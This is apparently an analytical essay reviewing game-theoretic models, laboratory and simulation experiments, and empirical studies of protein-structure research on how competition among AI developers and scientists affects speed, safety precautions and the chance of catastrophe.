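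In the game, Aschenbrenner's argument holds only if the risk is below the cut-off. A government that thinks the risk is 20 per cent gains nothing by building in secret, because a secret AI is just as likely to escape its control. But one government that puts the risk below the cut-off is enough to start a race. If the cut-off is 10 per cent and a rival puts the risk at 5 per cent, the rival will build in any case, so the more worried government will build too. The two may also disagree about the value of winning. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that a decision-maker who expects superintelligence to defeat ageing could value victory very highly. If victory is as good as disaster is bad, the cut-off rises to 50 per cent.

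Governments can't inspect each other's beliefs, so a treaty would have to verify what each side does, which the essay describes as the hard part. A successful pause could also make cooperation harder. If safety research during the pause cut the risk from 20 to 8 per cent, the stag hunt would turn into a prisoner's dilemma, and each side would be tempted to break the pause even if the other kept to it.

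This game assumes that the risk is the same whether or not the builder hurries, so it can explain why rivals build a dangerous technology but not why they would neglect to control it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, make the danger depend on haste. In their model, two countries either keep to a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less priority to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets *A* and the other gets *B*. Accelerating against a steady rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, but if either country accelerates, both bear a cost *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

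(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

For example, if being first is worth 8 more than being second, and accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, the expected gain is 1.6. If the shared loss from accelerating is 1, both countries accelerate. If it is 2, both keeping to the baseline is an equilibrium, but so is a joint race, because once one country accelerates, the other suffers the loss whether or not it does the same.

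Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. In this model, restraint gets harder as AGI approaches. With a cost of 1, accelerating brings a net gain of 0.6 if AGI arrives. If each round has a 10 per cent chance of producing AGI, a country will stay at the baseline if doing so earns it at least 0.07 more per round before AGI than accelerating would. If the chance is 50 per cent, the difference has to be at least 0.6. If Amodei is right that slowing down early would have achieved little, restraint is hardest when it would do the most good.

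### Keeping pace with safety

In practice, rivals can do more than build or pause. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. The capability frontier is the more advanced firm's capability. A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, and it advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Danger begins only when the frontier passes the threshold, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means staying exactly at the threshold, which carries no risk.

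Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own progress at full speed, and shrink at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Suppose that α is 10 per cent a year and β is 6 per cent, that the threshold moves at half of full speed, and that the hazard rate is constant beyond it. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow 2 per cent a year faster, which is half of 10 − 6. A firm that slows to the threshold's speed while its rival races gives up 5 per cent a year, half of the full 10. These two figures, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α in general, divide the possible outcomes into three regions:

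- If the hazard rate is below 2 per cent a year, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If it is between 2 and 5 per cent, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above 5 per cent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a firm on the threshold would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival raced on.

In the low-risk region, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they would not want a binding agreement to pace. They race because growth is worth the risk to them when they count only their own lost profits and not the harm to everyone else. Rivalry causes racing mainly in the middle region, where both would prefer to pace but each may race because it expects the other to.

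In the middle region, the outcome of one firm's restraint depends on how its rival responds. In one example, a firm that is slightly ahead slows to the threshold speed until its rival catches up. If the rival then slows to that speed too, both stay safe permanently. If the rival never slows, the firm has to resume the race without its lead and ends up about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had raced throughout.

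Firms can also wait too long to pause. Systems beyond the threshold remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. If the leader is already far past the threshold, pausing would leave most of the danger in place for a long time, so the leader prefers to keep racing and protect its lead. High risk therefore does not guarantee restraint once the technology is far ahead of the methods for controlling it.

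Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because the threshold moves faster and a firm that keeps to it gives up less growth. If the threshold moved at three quarters of full speed, the two cut-offs in the example would fall to 1 and 2.5 per cent. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, an improvement in safety could end restraint through risk compensation, because it made restraint less frightening to abandon.

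### Hidden progress and mistrust

AI companies often have more capable systems in-house than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between developing a system and deploying it. A new system earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead throughout the lag. That lead is permanent, because when the rival responds, it can go no faster than full speed. Pacing relies on the threat that cheating will start a race, and that threat is weaker if the cheating firm starts the race ahead.

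In the example above, with an interest rate of 5 per cent and a hazard rate of 2.1 per cent a year, the paper's formula implies that pacing can survive a lag of at most 13 months. At a hazard rate of 3 per cent, the limit is almost 12 years. These limits are generous, but they assume that profits grow slowly. If all the rates were ten times as high, which is closer to the speed of the AI industry, the limits would be about six weeks and 14 months. Above the upper cut-off, firms can sustain pacing whatever the lag, while below the lower one they can't sustain it even if everything is visible. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, could shorten the lag by working inside AI companies.

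Rivalry may make little difference if each firm can see at once when the other stops. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at full speed until they choose to stop for good. Further development raises the risk of disaster, and no risk remains once both have stopped. Neither firm goes beyond the point where the percentage growth in its profits from further development equals the hazard rate, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. A monopolist would stop at that point or earlier. It would stop at the same point if a firm's percentage gain from its own progress doesn't depend on how advanced its rival is.

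If firms learn of each other's decisions only after a long delay, a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time, and racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. Mistrust has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm would like to stop immediately if the other did, but suspects the other of being a type that never stops. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster. With a lot of trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

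Transparency can discourage firms from stopping immediately. A firm that will quickly learn of its rival's decision may prefer to wait and stop second, since it gains a little by staying in longer. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can therefore eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, and only much faster detection restores it.

### What a month of delay is worth

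None of these models measures the value of delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the source of the moving safety threshold, comes closest, but it does not measure time in months or years. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which compares an 18-month race among three laboratories with a 69-month common rule, puts a value on each month. It sums the hazard rates over the whole period to get a cumulative hazard, *H*, which makes the chance of catastrophe 1 − e^(−*H*). If that chance is 75 per cent, *H* is 1.39, and reducing *H* by 0.01, which the paper counts as 1 per cent, lowers the chance by about a quarter of a percentage point.

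At racing speed, another month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard by 10.8 per cent through extra safety knowledge, but adds 2.6 per cent through longer exposure to existing systems. The net reduction is 8.3 per cent, calculated from unrounded figures. Whether the laboratories wait depends on how this compares with what they lose by delaying a month.

If a common rule delays all three laboratories together, each loses only a month's interest, 0.25 per cent. They should then keep slowing down until another month would take less than 0.25 per cent off the hazard. A laboratory that waits alone also loses ground to its rivals. A one-month head start would raise its chance of winning commercial leadership from 33.3 to about 35 per cent, an increase of a twentieth. That prize is half of what the laboratory has at stake, so the month is worth another 2.5 per cent, or 2.75 per cent with interest.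 But the laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates. A month must therefore be worth three times 2.75 per cent to the industry, or about 8.3 per cent, before the laboratory will wait. This racing hurdle has three parts:

- 0.25 per cent is the interest.
- 0.50 per cent comes from ignoring two thirds of the danger, which triples the effect of the interest.
- 7.5 per cent comes from the contest for leadership, which is worth 2.5 per cent to the laboratory and which the ignored danger also triples.

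The table shows what happens when one or both causes of the race are absent. The 37-month figure comes from the paper's formula for arrival dates.

| | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Duration | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but each laboratory counts all the danger it creates | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
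| No contest, but each counts only a third | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the risk that comes from the contest depends on whether the contest or the laboratories' disregard for part of the danger is removed first. Replacing the race with a common rule removes both and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers it from 75 to 12 per cent, and so accounts for 91 per cent of the total reduction. If the laboratories first start to count all the danger, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 per cent. No single figure is correct, because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores most of the danger responds three times as strongly to every reward for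 speed.

The inputs are unmeasured judgements about a scenario. The AI Futures Project judged the duration and risk of the race, and also that strict safety rules could cut the risk to 40 per cent. The paper uses that last figure to work out how quickly safety knowledge grows. It assumes the size of the prize, then sets the strength of the contest so that the laboratories race at the assumed speed. Its finding that the contest is powerful is therefore not independent evidence of commercial pressure. If the race carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule would lower it to about 4 per cent, and the contest would account for an average of 44 per cent of the reduction.

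This model holds safety effort fixed, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* holds the speed of safety progress fixed, so neither can show whether rivalry takes people or money away from work on control.

When safety research improves, racing laboratories speed up, which cancels part of the reduction in risk. They wait only if waiting is worth at least 8.3 per cent, and better research does not change that threshold. If the same research produces more knowledge, less danger remains for another month of waiting to remove. Waiting is then worth less than 8.3 per cent at the old speed, so the laboratories speed up until it is worth that much again. In the cases the paper calculates, this cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. Even laboratories under a common rule would speed up a little, but they start from a much lower risk.

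In this model, each month of safety research cuts the remaining danger by about 8 per cent. Delay helps only because of this progress, so it would not help if researchers could learn nothing more until they had more advanced systems to study, which is close to how Amodei described the situation in 2023.

A faster takeoff also makes delay less valuable. If the full-speed period lasted 9 months instead of 18 and carried the same total danger, another month of exposure would add 6.4 per cent to the hazard instead of 2.6. If the research share stayed the same, the benefit of waiting would fall by almost half. If competition were as strong as before, the laboratories would put 95 per cent of their computing power into capability research, the most the model allows.

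### When only one party slows down

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories and finds that restraint by one achieves much less than a common rule. If one laboratory cuts its capability research to the 0.06 per cent that a common rule would set, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction from a rule that binds all three. A joint pledge would not last without enforcement, because another month at that slow pace is worth 0.25 per cent, below the minimum of 8.3 per cent that each laboratory requires. An agreement to audit safety without limiting speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, does not change that minimum.

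One country's restraint can achieve much more. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the same model to a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. The follower gets 81 per cent of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to absorb as it approaches, and ends up relying on its own slower research. When both had been moving at the same steady speed, the leader stays ahead for its original lead multiplied by

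(1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

where *u* is the follower's progress from absorbing discoveries divided by its progress from its own research. If *u* is 4, the multiplier is about 2. In Gan's full model, which allows for accelerating progress, a six-month lead likewise gives the leader 12 months before the follower catches up.

If the leader uses those 12 months for safety research, the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 per cent. A joint pause of the same length would lower it to 27 per cent, so the leader can achieve nearly all of that benefit alone. The three laboratories, by contrast, start level and learn nothing from each other. If much of a rival's speed comes from following the leader, the leader's own discoveries are helping the rival keep up.

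The 29 per cent figure rests on the strong assumption that the danger ends in both countries as soon as one of them finishes developing its AI. Gan also considers what happens if each country remains dangerous until it finishes. With a joint pause of 24 months, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent under the first assumption and 79 per cent under the second. For the first assumption to hold, the country that finishes first would have to be able to protect the world from its rival's AI, and the model includes no mechanism for this.

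The timing of restraint matters too. If the leader had no rival, a cap on monthly risk would lower the chance of it causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. With a racing follower, the same cap raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. The cap slows the leader mainly towards the end, when systems are most dangerous, and this gives the follower time to build equally dangerous systems with less safety knowledge. A leader that wants to hold back alone should therefore do so early, and stop holding back before it loses its lead.

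### Why a pause gets harder to keep

A joint pause can continue after those 12 months, but each country has to worry about the other resuming in secret. In Gan's example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, resuming without being detected is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If a cheating country is caught in time, it ends up in an open race. A 32 per cent chance of this is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5. But inspections that deter cheating at this level give limited protection against a country that cheats anyway, which would succeed about two times in three.

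The inspectors must find a secret programme before it catches up with the leader, and they have less time as the pause goes on because both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months while their AI stays at the same level. A secret programme would take 12 months to catch up if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year later, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. Inspections must therefore become more intensive and expensive. With Gan's assumed costs, they stop being worthwhile when the time to catch up falls below 6.9 months. The table shows the last month in which an agreement can hold.

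| | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Countries need two months to restart development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | never |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has equal computing power and relies on its own research | never |

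Matching safety research makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable, so both countries will pay for more inspections. Close rivals have the most difficulty beginning a pause, because a secret programme with equal computing power could make up a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Even they could begin one if inspections cost half as much.

Gan says the values in this example are not based on evidence, so the months are not forecasts. If each country instead faced the 80 per cent risk of the full race, it would at first rather keep waiting than answer a breakout by racing, so the threat to restart would not be believable and no amount of inspection would deter cheating. After about six months of joint safety research, a race would be survivable enough to make the threat believable. Inspection costs would then end the agreement in month 10.4.

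In this model, the warning time shrinks because computing power grows during the pause, not because of these payoffs. A treaty that froze computing power as well as capability would therefore keep the warning time constant.

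## Experiments and simulation games

The models described so far assume that developers weigh the danger, their own position and their rivals' likely moves, and then choose whatever benefits them most. Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave this way, and compare people who have a rival with people who don't.

### Answering before a rival

*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) made that comparison with 260 students at Arizona State University. Each student saw a grid of 25 black tiles, opened them one at a time to reveal yellow or blue, and guessed which colour was more common. Opening more tiles made the guess more reliable but took longer. For example, if the first seven tiles show six yellow and one blue, yellow is the majority colour about 88 per cent of the time. A correct guess earned 15 cents and a wrong one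 cost 15 cents.

Some students worked alone for 20 minutes. The others had no time limit but competed against the recorded answers of an earlier student who had worked alone, and they scored nothing on a grid if that student had solved it faster. Only the competitor gave them a reason to hurry. Students with a competitor opened 3.7 fewer tiles per grid (95 per cent interval 2.4 to 5.0) and were right about 7 percentage points less often (3 to 11). The result is unusually trustworthy because the journal approved the hypotheses and the analysis before the researchers collected the data.

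In another version of the game, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before opening each tile, so they could beat a competitor by working faster without giving up accuracy. Competition changed the time per problem by only 0.02 seconds, well within the margin of error. Students again opened about three fewer tiles and lost about 7 points of accuracy, so competition sped up their answers only by making them check less. Earlier experiments had found that competition makes people work harder, but Tiokhin and Derex suggest that their students may have preferred guessing early because it took less effort. The students also could not hire staff or raise money, as a company can in Lee and Wilde's model.

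Assignment to the two groups was not fully random. The first students all worked alone because no records existed yet, and later students competed whenever the researchers had an unused record. The recorded competitors also couldn't respond to them, so the experiment shows how people react to a rival but not how two rivals affect each other.

Tiokhin and Derex calculated that a player's best strategy depends on how careful the competitor is. A player does better by answering slightly sooner against someone who opens many tiles, and by opening more tiles against someone who guesses after very few, because the hasty competitor will often be wrong and leave the reward unclaimed. A careless competitor can therefore make caution more worthwhile. In industry, this might happen if one company's accident sends its customers to a safer competitor, but not if the accident ruins both companies.

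### Safe and unsafe development

Fernández Domingos and Han designed a game closer to an AI race by adapting a theoretical model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two online participants played companies developing the same technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them 1 step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, or nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

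Unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, and only if that player won or tied. The player's risk of losing everything earned in the race was the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for instance, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20 per cent risk. A player who finished behind got no prize but kept the earnings from each round.

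The table shows what two players could each expect to earn in a nine-round race if both always made the same choice, and how often the participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 64% |
| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 56% |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 56% |

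Two players who always chose Unsafe would do very badly under the higher maximum risks, but an occasional Unsafe choice could raise a player's expected earnings considerably. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 per cent and the rival always chooses Safe. A single Unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the whole prize at a risk of 10 per cent, and raises expected earnings from 59 to 99 units. The frequent Unsafe choices therefore do not prove that people were reckless or misunderstood the danger.

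Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and they expected people's choices between gambles in a separate task to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction.

Participants chose Unsafe more often in the 10 per cent version, but this is weak evidence that they were responding to the lower risk. The researchers added this version later, after people had not behaved as their model predicted, and 69 per cent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the 60 and 90 per cent versions. After adjustment for nationality, sex, age and attitude to gambles, the difference in Unsafe choices is no longer statistically significant.

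### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their registered predictions failed, the researchers ran exploratory analyses of 2,888 choices by 338 participants, and the paper's main findings come from these. The most consistent finding is that people chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an Unsafe move by the rival as after a Safe one (coefficient 0.607). If such a player had a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after a Safe move by the rival, the chance would be about 65 per cent after an Unsafe one.

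The association is weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more inclined towards Unsafe choices throughout the race. The odds are then only 1.3 times as high (coefficient 0.282), and the result falls just short of the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057). Part of what looks like a reaction to the rival may therefore be a lasting difference between pairs.

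The evidence is weaker for the finding that gave the paper its title, that falling behind leads to Unsafe choices. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about a third higher for each step a player was behind. This effect is barely significant with players' first-round choices included (*p* = 0.048) and not significant without them (*p* = 0.113). The coefficients also imply that after a round in which both had chosen Unsafe, players who were behind were slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that combines all situations, the leader was if anything a little more likely to choose Unsafe, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

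A likely reason for these mixed results is that Unsafe choices put players ahead. People who like to take risks will therefore often be leading, even if falling behind makes everyone more willing to take risks. Separating the two effects would require giving players head starts at random. Fernández Domingos and Han review earlier experiments on contests, which do suggest that people take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner gets a larger share of the reward. But few of those contests were repeated races in which risky choices both sped up progress and caused danger to accumulate.

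Every participant was in a race, which is the study's most important limitation for the question here. The paper recommends reducing competitive pressure, but the experiment never reduced it. People playing alone might have chosen Unsafe just as often because it paid more in every round. Those who copied a rival's Unsafe move may have feared losing, but they may also have taken it as a sign that Unsafe was sensible. The study therefore can't show that racing caused the Unsafe choices, only which situations within a race went with them.

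### Language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, play the game against copies of themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han were both on the team, so the study extends their experiment but is not an independent check of it.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 per cent of the time. All of them faced the same payoffs, so the incentives of a race alone do not determine how safely the players behave.

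Each model also behaved more uniformly than people did. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns, and people produced all of them. GPT-5-nano produced three of the patterns in 95 per cent of its games, and Claude Opus 5 produced only two. GPT-5.4-nano was more varied and chose Unsafe 54 per cent of the time, almost exactly the human rate, but its choices depended on different factors. In a statistical model of people's choices, the rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive power, compared with only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

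Some models were much more sensitive to danger than people were. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. For two identical players, this comes close to maximising their joint earnings in the table above. The rival's last move looked important in the statistics only because both copies were responding to the same risk.

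Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Theorists dispute whether more rivals make a race more dangerous, and these results can't settle the question because the payoffs changed with the number of players.

In the larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, which fits the idea that laggards take more risks. But when its instructions described an executive who liked large gambles, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). The researchers suspect that this result has the same problem as the human data, because a player who keeps choosing Unsafe tends to end up in the lead. Changing the executive from the most cautious type to the boldest raised the share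 of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a detailed comprehension test to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not among the seven models. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. A model can therefore make plausible moves without keeping track of the race, so its choices are weak evidence of how people or companies weigh safety.

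### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the future of AI, lets players negotiate and invent strategies the designers overlooked, which players in these experiments could not do. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge presents it as a training workshop for present and future decision-makers, who play politicians, company executives and their advisers. A game usually has four teams and lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). The teams represent governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

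*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of the people who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams tended to leave safety until the end, and some abandoned cooperation. No team delayed deploying a system over safety concerns. This resembles the deployment link described at the start, in which developers deploy without waiting for precautions.

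It is hard to tell whether rivalry caused this pattern, because the rules put the teams in a race from the beginning and no group played a version without one. If the rules reward speed, all 43 games may simply reproduce the designers' assumptions. The facilitators, who influence how a game unfolds, had also designed the game and written the study. They had written records of only 17 games, according to the study's 2024 preprint. Much of the evidence therefore depends on their memories, and dramatic betrayals are easier to remember than uneventful agreements.

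Another weakness is that players may know little about the roles they play. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019), which describes an early version of the game, reports that many players had some idea of what an American president cares about but not of what the head of an AI laboratory cares about. A player who knows little about the laboratory role may act out the popular image of a ruthless executive.

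Players also cooperated in the early games. Often, all players could do well only if they cooperated on safety and restricted some destabilising uses of AI. Players reached agreements more easily when they were inclined to cooperate, started early or recognised a common threat. The advantage of starting early fits Abraham and colleagues' model, in which restraint gets harder as AGI approaches. But the teams chose when to start cooperating, and those that trusted each other may have been more likely both to start early and to keep their agreements.

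Such games are more useful for finding possibilities that a formal model leaves out. Some players ignored the built-in system for research and development and proposed new products or organisations instead. A designer can turn a surprising move like this into a hypothesis and test it in a controlled experiment.

### What a decisive experiment would vary

The human experiments give stronger evidence that rivals affect people's choices than that position or risk does. Having a competitor made Tiokhin and Derex's students check less, and people in the AI race tended to follow a rival's Unsafe move. The evidence on falling behind depends on how the data are analysed, and people showed no clear response to the difference between a 60 and a 90 per cent maximum risk. The language models' results show that the game itself does not cause this indifference to risk.

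An experiment on whether rivalry itself makes people less careful would have to randomly assign participants to work with or without a rival. Removing the rival also removes the reward for finishing first, so the experiment would need three groups. One would work alone with no reward for speed, another would work alone with a reward for beating a set time, and the third would compete against a rival who typically finishes in that time. If the second and third groups were equally careless, the reward for speed would be enough to explain their carelessness, and a funding deadline like the one in the Osprey programme could have the same effect. Any additional carelessness in the third group would come from the rivalry.

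Researchers could test how people react to a rival's behaviour by having a computer play the rival and make Unsafe moves in randomly chosen rounds. Assigning head starts at random would show whether being behind makes people take risks. In some races, one player's accident should also wipe out the other's earnings. The models of catastrophic risk include shared harm of this kind, but in these experiments a player's mistakes harm only that player.

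None of the experiments measured a control gap, because players could be safe simply by choosing to be. In a better test, players would divide their time between building a technology and learning to control it, and could start using the technology before they had finished the control work. The experimenter could then record when players started using the technology and when they finished the control work, and see whether the gap was longer when they had a rival.

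This would take an experiment about the size of Fernández Domingos and Han's, which 340 people completed. In their data, the share of Unsafe choices varied between participants with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. With a similar spread, about 90 people in each group working alone and at most 180 in the group with human rivals, or about 360 in total, would usually be enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points.

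## Measured races among scientists and companies

The players in these experiments didn't have to invent anything and had only a few pounds at stake. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, compete for discoveries that can make their careers. Their field also has an objective record of the quality of each team's work. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used this record to test whether competition to publish first makes research faster and worse.

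### Racing to solve proteins

The record is the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that opened in 1971 with 7 entries and held nearly 150,000 by 2018. Since the late 1990s, most journals have required scientists to deposit a structure there before publishing it. To solve a structure, a scientist usually grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Spending longer on the crystals or the model can improve the result.

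Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They measured four things:

- **Potential** is the number of citations a structure was likely to attract, judged only by what scientists knew beforehand, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers on the protein. These predictions explain about 18 per cent of the variation in how structures actually ranked.
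- **Competition** means that a second team had already deposited the same structure when the first team's version became public.
- **Speed** is the time from the X-ray experiment to the deposit. It leaves out growing the crystals, which is often the slowest stage.
- **Quality** combines three scores: how fine a detail the X-ray data show, how well the model predicts data held back from the fitting, and how much of the protein chain bends at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks these scores, so scientists can't inflate them.

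They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, an increase of more than 60 per cent on a base of about 6 per cent. Scientists finished these structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a typical high-potential structure was worse than about three quarters of the low-potential ones.

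Hill and Stein checked whether the difference in quality arose because important proteins were harder to solve. When they adjusted for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, the difference shrank by only a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same person, in case careless scientists were choosing the most promising projects. The difference in quality was still about 0.5 standard deviations, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

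### Scientists with less reason to hurry

About a fifth of the structures came from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that set out to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories, so they had much less to gain from being first. If important proteins are harder to solve, they should be harder for these groups too. Hill and Stein therefore subtracted the groups' results from those of the other laboratories and attributed the remaining difference to competition. The table applies their estimates to the same two levels of potential.

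| High-potential compared with low-potential structures | Other laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray experiment to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 2 months longer | over 4 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.7 lower | 0.3 lower | 0.4 |

The structural-genomics groups took more time with important proteins, while the other laboratories took less. For proteins with low potential, the quality of their work was about the same. The 0.4 figure may be an underestimate, because the structural-genomics groups published some papers and may have competed a little themselves.

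Even so, these groups deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average, mainly because they seldom stopped to write a paper. The comparison shows that scientists can work quickly without a race for credit. It doesn't show that competition slows a field down, because these groups also had larger teams and worked on simpler proteins.

The evidence is weakest for races that actually happened. Protein structures in a race reached the archive about five months sooner than others, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein argue that scientists rarely know whether a rival exists, so how much they rush depends on how likely a race seems, not on whether one is under way. They therefore compared human proteins with those of other organisms, because medical interest makes a race over a human protein 3.3 percentage points more likely. Scientists finished the structures of human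 proteins about two months sooner, and the quality was 0.2 standard deviations lower. This supports their argument unless human proteins are harder to solve for reasons other than size.

A survey experiment avoids the problem by randomly assigning what scientists were told about competition. It asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. On average, they expected to finish in 11 months if they read that a rival team was very likely, and in 17 months if they read that one was unlikely. Those told that a rival was very likely also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 per cent lower on an index of six precautions, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis.

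The cut in time was therefore ten times as large as the cut in checks. Some of the time saved may come from working harder or dropping other projects. But the index records only whether a scientist would do a check, not how thoroughly, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are. A wider survey asked the same questions in fields from ecology to optics. More than 8,000 scientists answered, fewer than one in ten of those invited. In every field they expected to finish sooner if they had a rival, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks.

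### Repairing rushed work

Other scientists later recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing. Hill and Stein measured this by replacing each first structure with the best version deposited since. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version appeared after 4.1 years.

The repairs were expensive because a better structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. Suppose a scientist could produce a good structure in a year but rushes out a cruder one in six months. A second scientist who wants the good version must start almost from scratch and take a year, so together they spend 18 months on work that one could have done in 12. Hill and Stein contrast this with a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 bird species that the ornithologist Charles Sibley published in 1960. If Sibley had rushed out a survey of half as many species, someone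 else could have added the rest without repeating his work.

They estimate that racing has cost the field between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming each repeated structure cost about $120,000. The lower figure counts only repeats that fully made up the lost quality, and the higher one counts every repeat. Allowing for uncertainty in the cost of a repeat widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion. These estimates may be too high, since better equipment would probably have led scientists to redo some structures anyway.

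The delay matters most when a rushed structure is too crude to use. Designing a drug to fit a protein requires a fairly precise structure, and about 35 per cent of the first structures from ordinary laboratories fall short of the usual standard for X-ray detail. A race might produce a structure four months sooner but below that standard, when a careful team would have met it. If the improved version then takes the average 3.1 years to appear, drug designers wait almost three years longer than they would have without the race. In terms of the control gap, the race speeds up the technology and delays the work that makes it fit for use.

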